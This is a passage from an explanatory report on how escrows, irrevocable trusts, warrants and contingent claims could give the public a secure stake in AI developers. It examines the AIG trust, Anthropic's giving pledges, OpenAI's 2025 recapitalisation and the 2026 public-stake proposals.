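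If a developer gave every citizen a contingent security, it would probably insist on similar restrictions to avoid the risk of millions of small lawsuits. Citizens would then depend on a single trustee. The developer shouldn't choose that trustee, and the contract should let citizens replace it by a simple vote.

### Triggers and calculation agents

A contract can also name an independent calculation agent, a person or firm that works out whether a payment is due and how much. An agent could have helped in Argentina by applying the adjustment rule in 2014, provided it had access to the data behind the published figures. It would have done little for Celgene's shareholders, because they and Bristol-Myers agreed on the approval date but disagreed about the reason for it.

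The contract should specify how far the agent's authority extends. Bristol-Myers's purchase of another company, Padlock Therapeutics, led to a dispute over a $450 million payment, and a Delaware judge had to decide whether the contract sent the question to an expert or an arbitrator. An expert usually settles a narrow technical point, while an arbitrator acts more like a private judge. The judge chose arbitration because other parts of the contract treated the two roles as different, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers’ $450 Million Earnout Pay Fight Sent to Arbitrator* (2025).

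For an AI developer, each likely trigger has a different weak point.

| Trigger | Who produces the figure | How the developer could influence it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | Investors, while the shares trade | Delay good news, or delist the shares | An average over many months, and a valuer whom the developer doesn't choose |
| Profit | The company, with an auditor's approval | Move profit to an affiliate or into a later year | Count affiliates, and add several years together |
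| Profit as a share of world output | The company and a body such as the IMF | Argue for the most convenient measure of output | Name the data series, and say what replaces it |
| A technical milestone by a set date | A regulator or testing organisation | Submit its system late | No deadline, or a small reduction for each week of delay |

The Windfall Clause would need the third safeguard, because the IMF measures world output in two ways. One uses market exchange rates. The other adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which makes the total well over 50% larger. A company whose profit was just above the threshold of 0.1% of world output on the first measure would fall below it on the second and owe nothing.

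A warrant with a strike price of one cent, no expiry date and no condition other than payment would avoid most disputes about triggers. It would still need protection against dividends, dilution and mergers. It would also cost the developer almost as much as giving away the shares, whereas a claim that pays only if the company is very successful is attractive to the developer because its initial cost is low.

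## What does holding the shares in escrow or in a trust secure?

A developer may want to issue shares for the public today but stop a public fund from selling them too early, or make the gift depend on a later event. Someone else must then hold the shares. In an escrow, an agent such as a bank holds them and follows written instructions. In an irrevocable trust, trustees own them and must use their own judgment on behalf of the beneficiaries. Either way, the public needs less from the developer later, but it depends on the agent or the trustees, and on whoever can give them orders.

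### Escrow, step by step

Suppose a developer has issued 900 shares and wants the public to own 10% of the company. The board issues 100 new shares and delivers them to a bank. The developer, the bank and a public fund sign an agreement that the bank will release the shares to the fund on 1 January 2032. If the directors have changed their minds by then, they can't hold the shares back, because the bank already has them.

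Under a similar-looking agreement, the developer might only promise to issue 100 shares to the bank in 2032. The bank would hold no shares until then, and if the board refused to issue them, the fund would have only a contract claim, as it would under a profit pledge. The fund can tell which agreement it has by checking the company's register on the day of signing, which should show 1,000 issued shares if the bank already holds its 100, or 900 if the developer has only promised them.

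With a fixed release date, the directors don't have to certify anything, and the parties have less to dispute. Escrow agents avoid taking sides, so they usually keep disputed shares until the parties agree or a court decides. Even a weak objection from the developer can therefore cause a long delay.

### Votes, dividends and insolvency

The agreement should specify who owns the shares until the bank releases them. If the register lists the fund as the holder, the fund can vote the shares and receive dividends, while the bank controls only the transfer. The parties can instead have the bank hold the dividends and release them with the shares. If the shares still belong to the developer, nobody can vote them, because Delaware law bars a company from voting its own shares, and any dividend on them would go back to the developer.

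Escrow protects the public if the developer refuses to pay, but it helps little if the developer becomes insolvent. Although the developer's creditors generally can't take shares that belong to the fund, shareholders are paid last, so the shares will probably be worthless.

If a founder places existing shares in escrow, a different risk is that the founder can go bankrupt while the company does well. The founder's creditors can then claim any interest the founder kept, such as a right to recover the shares if the release condition is not met. If the bank holding the shares fails, its creditors normally have no claim on shares it holds separately for others.

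### Can the parties cancel the escrow?

The parties to an escrow can usually change or cancel it by jointly instructing the agent. If the developer appoints the fund's managers, it effectively controls both parties. It can then have them tell the bank holding the shares to return all 100, and the bank will normally comply.

Citizens could argue that the parties made the contract for the public's benefit. American courts sometimes let such beneficiaries sue, and may stop the parties from changing the deal once the beneficiaries have relied on it. But many business contracts expressly deny rights to outsiders. A safer agreement would require the signature of a public representative whom the developer can't appoint or dismiss.

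### What an irrevocable trust adds

In a trust, the developer issues the 100 shares to trustees, who then legally own them. The trustees must follow the trust's terms, act loyally towards the beneficiaries, manage the shares prudently and account for what they do. If a trustee sells the shares cheaply to a friend, a court can make that trustee repay the loss. The developer keeps only the powers the trust agreement gives it.

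An irrevocable trust can sometimes still be changed or ended. In many American states, the giver and all the beneficiaries can agree to end a private one, usually with a court's approval. Hundreds of millions of citizens, some of them children, could hardly all consent, but the trust agreement might let a representative consent for them. The public thus has reason to look closely at who that representative is.

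A trust for the whole public also has to fit a legal form. A private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, and many states limit how long it can last. A charitable trust is exempt from both restrictions, but its purpose must be one the law treats as charitable, such as relieving poverty or advancing education. Equal payments to everyone might not qualify. In 1951 Virginia's highest court ruled that a trust paying equal sums to young schoolchildren before the Easter and Christmas holidays was not charitable, although it was generous. A developer could define the trust's purpose as helping people who have lost work or income, or name a public fund or a government as the sole beneficiary.

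Usually only the state attorney general can sue the trustees of a charitable trust, as with the distributor of a profit pledge, and an attorney general may have other priorities. In 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey and supports a school for disadvantaged children considered selling the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale to protect the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. An attorney general might be equally protective of a large local AI developer, which is another reason to let an independent person sue the trustees as well.

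### The AIG Credit Facility Trust

When the American insurer AIG nearly collapsed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), part of the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. In return, AIG had to issue preferred shares carrying almost 80% of the votes. But government lawyers concluded that neither the New York Fed nor the Treasury had the authority to own a controlling stake, according to *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, a Yale case study. Owning the company would also have given the New York Fed a conflict of interest as its lender. The New York Fed therefore created a trust to hold the shares for the sole benefit of the Treasury.

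In March 2009 AIG issued 100,000 preferred shares to the trust for $500,000. The three trustees were the registered owners, and the shares were convertible into about 77.9% of AIG's ordinary shares. At first AIG couldn't have honoured a conversion. The trust would have needed roughly 10.6 billion new ordinary shares, but AIG's charter authorised only 5 billion in total and it had already issued about 3 billion. At the 2009 annual meeting, shareholders approved a reverse split that turned every 20 issued shares into one. This left about 150 million shares issued and 4.85 billion available to issue, and reduced the number the trust needed to about 530 million. A public trust with 10% would not have most of the votes, as this trust did at that meeting.

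The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* describes the trustees as "fully independent", with absolute discretion over the shares. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) partly supports this. It barred trustees from working for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, or having a close relative who did. They also couldn't have a material financial interest in the New York Fed or AIG, apart from exceptions such as a Federal Reserve pension. They couldn't elect anyone to AIG's board who had been a senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the previous year. By 2010 the trust had nominated 11 of AIG's 13 directors.

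But the same agreement gave the New York Fed considerable power. It chose the trustees and their successors, controlled the defence of lawsuits against the trust and had to approve any sale of shares. The agreement also required the trustees to vote for several charter changes, one of which let preferred shares owned by the Treasury rank ahead of the trust's. This did the Treasury little harm because it benefited from both holdings, but it would have hurt a public beneficiary with no other shares. If only two trustees were available and they disagreed, they had to follow the recommendation of AIG's independent directors, so those directors could decide how the company's largest shareholder voted.

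These clauses show what to look for in a public trust.

| Clause | AIG trust | Safer version for a public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors could end the trust by withdrawing its legal authorisation | The developer has no power to end it |
| Amendment | The New York Fed and the trustees could fix ambiguities and deal with unforeseen events | A court must approve any change, after hearing the public's representative |
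| Removal of trustees | The other trustees could remove one unanimously, and the New York Fed could remove one for neglecting the job | The developer has no say in removals or replacements |
| Power to sell | The trustees needed the New York Fed's approval | The trustees decide, but can't sell to insiders without an independent valuation |
| Mergers | The trust kept any shares it received in a successor company | The same |
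| Governing law | Federal law applied first, then New York law, in a federal court in New York | A court that the developer is unlikely to influence |
| Enforcement | Only the New York Fed and the trustees had rights under the agreement | An independent representative can sue too |

An amendment clause is hard to judge if the agreement containing it isn't public. Shortly before Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, the forum writer loops (2026) observed in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement behind the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't been published. Anthropic's charter at the time gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such power would have had to be in that agreement.

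The AIG trust ended on 14 January 2011, when AIG repaid the New York Fed's loan and the trustees converted the preferred shares into about 563 million ordinary shares and transferred them to the Treasury. The Yale study reports that the Treasury had sold all its AIG shares by the end of 2012, and that the shares from the trust brought in almost $17.6 billion. The trustees had worked on a plan to sell the shares themselves but apparently never used it.

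The trust therefore delivered what it held, but it never faced a powerful company trying to take the shares back. AIG depended on government loans, and the trustees controlled most of its votes. When a shareholder sued the New York Fed, a federal court held that federal law overrode Delaware's fiduciary duty rules because they would have interfered with the rescue. A public trust that relied on those rules might lose their protection if the federal government became closely involved with an AI developer.

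### The Anthropic founders' pledges

The Anthropic founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are much weaker than an irrevocable trust. Before the listing, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put the founders' combined holdings at about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

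Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's stock market filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and neither Canelakes nor Sataua reports that any founder has irrevocably transferred shares under the pledge. After the listing in November 2026, the founders also entered a lock-up of up to 365 days, during which they can't freely sell their shares, though some shares may become available after about 180 days.

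Until the founders give the shares away, they can keep the dividends, change their minds or lose shares to personal creditors. It is reasonable to argue for waiting because nobody knows which causes will most need the money in ten years, but a trust with a broad purpose could leave that choice open while preventing the founders from taking the shares back. The founders would also keep control. Sataua explains that a founder keeps a say over the founders' controlling share by retaining just 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the listing.

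Anthropic has gone further with its Public Benefit Fund, which already holds 5% of the company. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Unless the fund's rules prevent it, Anthropic could redirect the shares to its own use, and its creditors could claim them. Canelakes reports that Anthropic plans to disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

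Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as the news site TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

Employees' gifts may become irrevocable sooner. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, and Anthropic matches each pledged share with one or three more, depending on how long the employee has worked there. Some of these gifts go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by charities. Employees can't take back shares given to these funds, but they can advise on where the money goes. The funds have no annual payout requirement, so an irrevocable gift may still take years to help anyone.

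### A trust that holds 10%

Suppose the developer with 900 shares issues 100 new ones today to an irrevocable trust whose beneficiary is a public fund. The trustees vote the shares and pass any dividends to the fund immediately. For the first five years, they can't sell or release any shares. They then release ten a year to the fund, which may keep or sell them, until none are left in the trust after year 15.

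The trustees must release all the remaining shares early if a published measure shows that people urgently need the money. The trigger could be a fall of five percentage points in the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 that lasts a full year. If a government stops publishing the figure or changes its definition, the trustees must still release the shares on the fixed dates. If employment were the only trigger, the trust might never release anything, because a developer could become dominant without causing such a fall.

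How many of the fund's shares are at risk depends on when the developer gains influence over the courts. If that happens at the end of year 10, the fund will already have received 50 shares and may have sold some of them, but the 50 still in the trust will be at risk.

Waiting to sell can be better than selling early, even if the trust might lose its shares. Suppose each share trades at $1 billion because investors see a 10% chance that the developer will dominate the economy, making a share worth $10 billion, and a 90% chance that shares will become worthless. If the developer does dominate, the trust has only a 50% chance of keeping its shares, although private investors keep theirs. Ignoring interest and dividends, the fund gets $1 billion for each share it sells now. Each share it leaves in the trust is worth $0.5 billion on average, but $5 billion on average if the developer dominates.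 With these numbers, waiting is better only if a dollar would be worth more than 2.25 times as much to the public if the developer dominates as it would be otherwise. This could be true if AI had taken away many people's wages. Releasing the shares in stages avoids relying entirely on either outcome.

The design only partly answers the four questions that apply to any claim on a developer.

| Question | What the trust settles | What remains open |
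|---|---|---|
| Who can create competing claims? | The trustees can't borrow against the 100 shares | The developer's board can borrow or dilute the trust's stake, unless the charter prevents it |
| Who decides on payment? | Dates and a public statistic decide when the fund receives shares | The board decides whether to pay dividends |
| Who can change the terms? | Nobody can change the release rules without a court's approval | Other shareholders can change the charter, unless the trust's class has a veto |
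| Who enforces the claim? | The trustees can sue the developer, and an independent representative can sue the trustees | Both need judges who are willing to rule against the developer |

The trustees will also need money before they can sue anyone. AIG paid its trust's running costs, and the New York Fed had to pay them if AIG didn't, but the trustees couldn't sell shares to cover expenses. A public trust that depended on the developer for its legal budget would struggle to challenge the developer, and dividends might not arrive for years. The developer could add cash to the trust at the start, or the trust agreement could let the trustees sell a few shares early, since a single share at $1 billion could pay for decades of legal work.

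## What did OpenAI's nonprofit gain and lose by exchanging profit rights for shares?

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has held both a claim on future profits and shares. From 2019 it was entitled to all the profit left after investors and staff had received their capped returns. In an October 2025 recapitalisation, it exchanged that right for ordinary shares. OpenAI is the most direct case for comparing the two routes, but the comparison is imperfect because the nonprofit controlled the company throughout, and the holder of an ordinary profit pledge would not.

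### The capped-profit design

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary four years later to pay for computing power. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), the company said it would cap the return of every investor and employee at a level negotiated in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If it succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

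This was like a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100%, and the nonprofit had more power to enforce it than an outside distributor would, because its board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors.

The nonprofit's claim depended heavily on the level of the caps, which was negotiable. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits, apparently for new investments. The press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would be 15.4 times as high after 15 years.

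Under the old design, new investment could also shrink the nonprofit's right to profits above investors' caps without anyone breaking a promise, much as new shares can dilute a stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If the investors in that round had been capped at ten times their investment, they alone could have received $1.22 trillion before reaching their limit.

### What replaced it

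The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% belonged to other investors and current and former employees. Returns are no longer capped for any shareholder.

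The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it additional shares only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would require growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires in 2040, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI calls the potential addition "significant" but hasn't published its size.

The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. It could also keep that control while its economic stake shrank.

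### What each claim would pay

Let V be the company's value and C the total of all the caps. The old claim pays V − C when V is larger than C, and nothing otherwise. The new one pays 26% of V, plus whatever the warrant adds.

OpenAI has never published C, so the table uses two guesses. The lower is $1 trillion, based on $100 billion of capped investment with an average cap of ten times the amount invested. The higher, $15.4 trillion, adds 15 years of growth at 20% a year. The table assumes that the warrant has a strike price of ten times the October 2025 share price, covers 10 shares for every 100 that existed then, and is settled in shares with no cash payment. It also assumes that OpenAI issues no other shares after October 2025. All values are as of the day the warrant expires, and V is treated as all the money that owners would ever receive. The table leaves out a stake of about 2% that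 the nonprofit reportedly held alongside its right to the excess.

| Value of the company | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | Old claim, caps of $15.4 trillion | 26% of the shares | 26% plus the assumed warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.13 trillion | $0.13 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $0 | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $34.6 trillion | $13 trillion | $16.0 trillion |

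At a $5 trillion valuation, the share price has risen exactly tenfold, so the warrant is still worth nothing. At $50 trillion, the warrant gives the Foundation about 8.9 new shares for every 100 existing ones, raising its stake from 26% to 32%.

The nonprofit's shares are worth more than its old profit rights would have been if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if it does spectacularly well. With caps of $1 trillion, the two are worth the same when the company is valued at about $1.35 trillion, not far above the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November 2026. With caps of $15.4 trillion, they are worth the same at about $22 trillion.

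A larger warrant would narrow the gap, but to match even the $34.6 trillion in the bottom row, it would have to cover about 185 shares for every 100 in existence.

The old claim would have paid most in the outcomes where OpenAI became powerful enough to avoid paying. At $50 trillion and with the lower caps, the old claim was worth about three times as much as the new one, so it was better only if it was at least a third as likely to be honoured as the new one. With the higher caps, it had to be nearly half as likely. The reports about the 20% increases, if correct, give some reason to doubt that it was, because investors had already obtained better terms before the nonprofit received any excess profit. But the nonprofit's control of the company gave the old claim real protection, and shares in a dominant firm aren't safe either.

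### What the Class N stock protects

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing the recapitalisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six things the company cannot do without the Foundation's written consent while the Foundation holds the Class N stock.

| Act that needs consent | Does the veto protect the Foundation's economic stake? |
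|---|---|
| Changing the corporate governance guidelines | No |
| Changing the charter article that states the mission | No |
| Selling material assets, or completing a merger or other deal that counts as a liquidation | Partly. It could stop a cheap sale of the business, but perhaps not a cheap licence |
| Issuing more Class N shares | No. It protects control of the board |
| Creating or issuing shares that vote on the election of directors, apart from certain Class B shares | No, because the company can issue shares without that vote |
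| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N | No. It covers the Foundation's rights under Class N, not its ordinary shares |

The vetoes are carefully drafted to protect control. The last one expressly covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", the kind of wording that Juniper's early investors lacked. But none of the six vetoes stops OpenAI from selling ordinary shares to investors or granting them to staff, and neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's description mentions a top-up or pre-emptive right.

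The charter allows OpenAI to issue more shares. It authorises 17.87 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. New preferred shares might also rank ahead of the Foundation's common shares.

The Foundation has an indirect defence against value dilution, because it can replace directors who sell shares too cheaply. Whether it would do so depends on who runs the Foundation.

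### How far has the stake fallen?

In March 2026 OpenAI closed a funding round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI*. The existing shares were therefore worth $730 billion. If the Foundation bought nothing and OpenAI issued no other shares, the Foundation's stake became:

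26% × 730 / 852 = 22.3%

That stake was worth about $190 billion. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). The last row of the table treats that valuation as including the new money.

| Date | Value of the company | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
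| March 2026 | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1,250 billion | 22.1% | $276 billion |

The Foundation's stake fell by almost four percentage points, but it lost no money because new investors paid far more per share than the October 2025 price. OpenAI's funding rounds before the recapitalisation had earlier diluted Microsoft's stake in the same way, from 32.5% to about 27%, according to OpenAI's announcement of new terms for their partnership.

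Reported figures for the Foundation's holding differ. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics whose update was signed by lawyers from two advocacy organisations, put the stake at close to $200 billion in September, which fits the calculation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the Foundation had $150 billion of equity, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. That would be 17.6% of $852 billion, yet the same article gives the stake as 27%. Aguilar and Bracy still used 26% in July. Some sources are probably repeating older figures.

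The calculation is uncertain, partly because $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If OpenAI hadn't yet issued the shares for that $35 billion, the Foundation's stake after the March round was 23.2%, still worth $190 billion. Shares granted to staff would lower the percentage.

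Dilution also raises the company value needed to meet the warrant's target. With only the shares OpenAI had in October 2025, a tenfold share price meant a company worth $5 trillion. With the shares sold since then, it means about $5.9 trillion. On the November terms, the share price has slightly more than doubled.

Dilution also slightly weakens the Foundation's control. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take 90% of the other votes when the Foundation holds 26%, and 86% when it holds 22.1%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

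### Was the exchange fair?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the harshest case against the deal in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, including those interests. He thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

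Estimates of a fair share differ so much because the fair percentage depends almost entirely on the chance of extreme success. Suppose OpenAI was worth $500 billion because it had a 1% chance of being worth $50 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. With caps of $1 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps was worth $490 billion on average, or 98% of the company. Now suppose OpenAI instead had a 50% chance of being worth $1 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. The average is still $500 billion, but the old claim could never have paid anything, so the nonprofit's 26% was a windfall. In 2019, OpenAI itself predicted that success would bring far more than the caps allowed.

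Not For Private Gain was more cautious, saying it would welcome shares and a warrant that together matched the expected value of the old rights, but thought this unlikely. It measured that value by the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. Outsiders couldn't check whether the values matched because they didn't know the caps or the size of the warrant. The paper also worried that a warrant tied to a tenfold rise would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution in releasing AI models.

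OpenAI defends the exchange partly on timing. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The old right to profits might have paid nothing for decades, while the Foundation can spend its new wealth earlier. It committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, but so far it has spent slowly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain noted that this was less than 1% of its wealth, compared with the 5% that American law requires of private foundations.

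OpenAI also says that ordinary shares help it raise capital and attract staff, which could make the whole company more valuable. That could compensate the nonprofit, but only if the increase were large. Suppose the company would have reached $5 trillion under the old design, with caps totaling $1 trillion, paying the nonprofit $4 trillion. With the warrant assumed earlier, the new company would have to reach about $13 trillion for the nonprofit to do as well.

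The nonprofit's terms improved under pressure. In January 2025 the press reported that it would get a stake of about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. By May, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) was defending a version in which the nonprofit kept control and became a significant shareholder. In September, Taylor (2025) put the stake at more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*.

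### Did anyone independent check the price?

Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition of more than 50 organisations has campaigned against the restructuring, say no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They argue that a court or regulator could therefore still require OpenAI to give the nonprofit more shares.

OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also reviewed the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired its own lawyers and its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of its main concerns. But the announcement didn't include a value for the rights the nonprofit gave up or a finding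 by Moelis that the price was fair.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and would not oppose the plan in court. But the California memorandum relies on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The state's decision also depends on the accuracy of the information OpenAI provided, and the state can still act if OpenAI left out an important fact.

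Experts argued about the nonprofit's treatment again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. An expert witness, Schizer, said the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the for-profit company and Microsoft. Harvard law professor John Coates disagreed and said some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, Local News Matters reported. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding vision, so the verdict didn't set a fair price for the nonprofit's rights.

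### Who would enforce the Foundation's rights?

When OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. This is awkward for a shareholder that may have to challenge the company. Suppose that in 2040 the Foundation believes its warrant entitles it to 9 shares for every 100, and the company offers 5. Most of the people deciding whether to sue would also be directors of the company. OpenAI's 2019 rules kept directors with a financial stake from voting on payouts to investors, whereas the memorandum's main remedy for dual directors is annual training on their duties to each board.

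OpenAI also promised the attorneys general that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. By September it had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain, and the two directors it had appointed in July joined both boards. The Foundation also had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. Even two directors who served only on the Foundation's board would be a small minority of its members.

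Some evidence suggests that the Foundation can still restrain the company. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for delays to AI models and had met no resistance. But delaying a release is different from winning a dispute over trillions of dollars of shares.

The attorneys general are the main outside enforcers. Not For Private Gain says they may now supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because the agreements require regular meetings and public reports. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. California can also charge the Foundation for expert advice. The notice requirement doesn't cover giving up the warrant or selling the ordinary shares cheaply, though the state could still challenge either as a misuse of charitable assets.

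The memorandum can end if both sides agree in writing, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it. The state also has an economic interest in staying on good terms with the company. OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, and the opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. A larger OpenAI would have more to offer the state in return for leniency.

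Aguilar and Bracy reported in July 2026 that the California attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They didn't say whether it covers the price of the exchange.

OpenAI's planned stock market listing should settle some of the factual questions. The public version of its filing should show the Foundation's exact stake and may reveal the terms of the warrant. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new date. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first of the annual public reports it promised the attorneys general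 to confirm that the Class N powers will survive the listing. The group also wants OpenAI to confirm that any shares it gives the US government won't come from the Foundation.

The listing will probably dilute the Foundation's stake again. If OpenAI sold $100 billion of new shares when the existing ones were worth $1.25 trillion, the stake would fall from 22.1% to about 20.4%. But a listing would help the Foundation in another way, because many outside investors would then set the share price on which its warrant depends. That price now comes from a few private deals that OpenAI negotiates.

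## What would the public stakes in AI companies proposed in 2026 provide?

In 2026, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed giving Americans shares in AI companies. OpenAI suggested that leading developers voluntarily hand over about 5% of their shares. Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies issue enough new shares for the US Treasury to own half of each company. Both plans would provide shares rather than a promise of future profits, but neither guarantees that citizens would receive any income from the shares.

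### OpenAI's 5% offer

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and distribute the returns to citizens. In early July the Financial Times reported a more specific plan. According to GMA Network's summary, each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which was built from the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

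A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Divided among roughly 342 million US residents, that is about $125 each. Residents could receive this one-off sum in cash only if the fund sold every share. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would give each person about $6 annually. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth about $183 a person and the yearly payment would be about $9.

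If OpenAI issued new shares for the fund, its existing shareholders would bear the cost. They include the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose stake was worth about $276 billion in November and which would lose about $14 billion. The parties would also have to settle what voting rights the government's shares carry and whether to renegotiate the Foundation's control rights (The Next Web, 2026).

In June, President Trump told reporters that a partnership between the public and the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). But his cabinet had not agreed on a structure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*).

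The July reports described the talks with OpenAI as very preliminary and gave no timeline. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* added that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. In September, Not For Private Gain requested an assurance about the Foundation's shares, which suggests that the terms had not yet been settled.

Other developers showed less interest. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was not taking part in the plan, and by early July neither Google nor Meta had signalled that it would join. Anthropic has instead suggested a "digital dividend", which would use taxes on the AI sector to fund payments to Americans. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own equity but couldn't support 50%. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that industry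 supporters have talked about stakes of 1% to 5%.

Some companies and founders have since made separate promises. SpaceX (2026), Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of his AI developer xAI, said in November that it would contribute one newly issued share to every active Trump Account, which would dilute all its shareholders. Musk promised to match the gift from his own holdings, at a cost only to himself. His half must wait until a lock-up ends in June 2027, according to Lin's *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (2026). Bessent has also said that an Anthropic co-founder plans a large gift to the accounts, but he did not name the donor or the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

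Millions of children with one share each would be in a weaker position than a single fund, because none of them could negotiate a top-up right or a veto.

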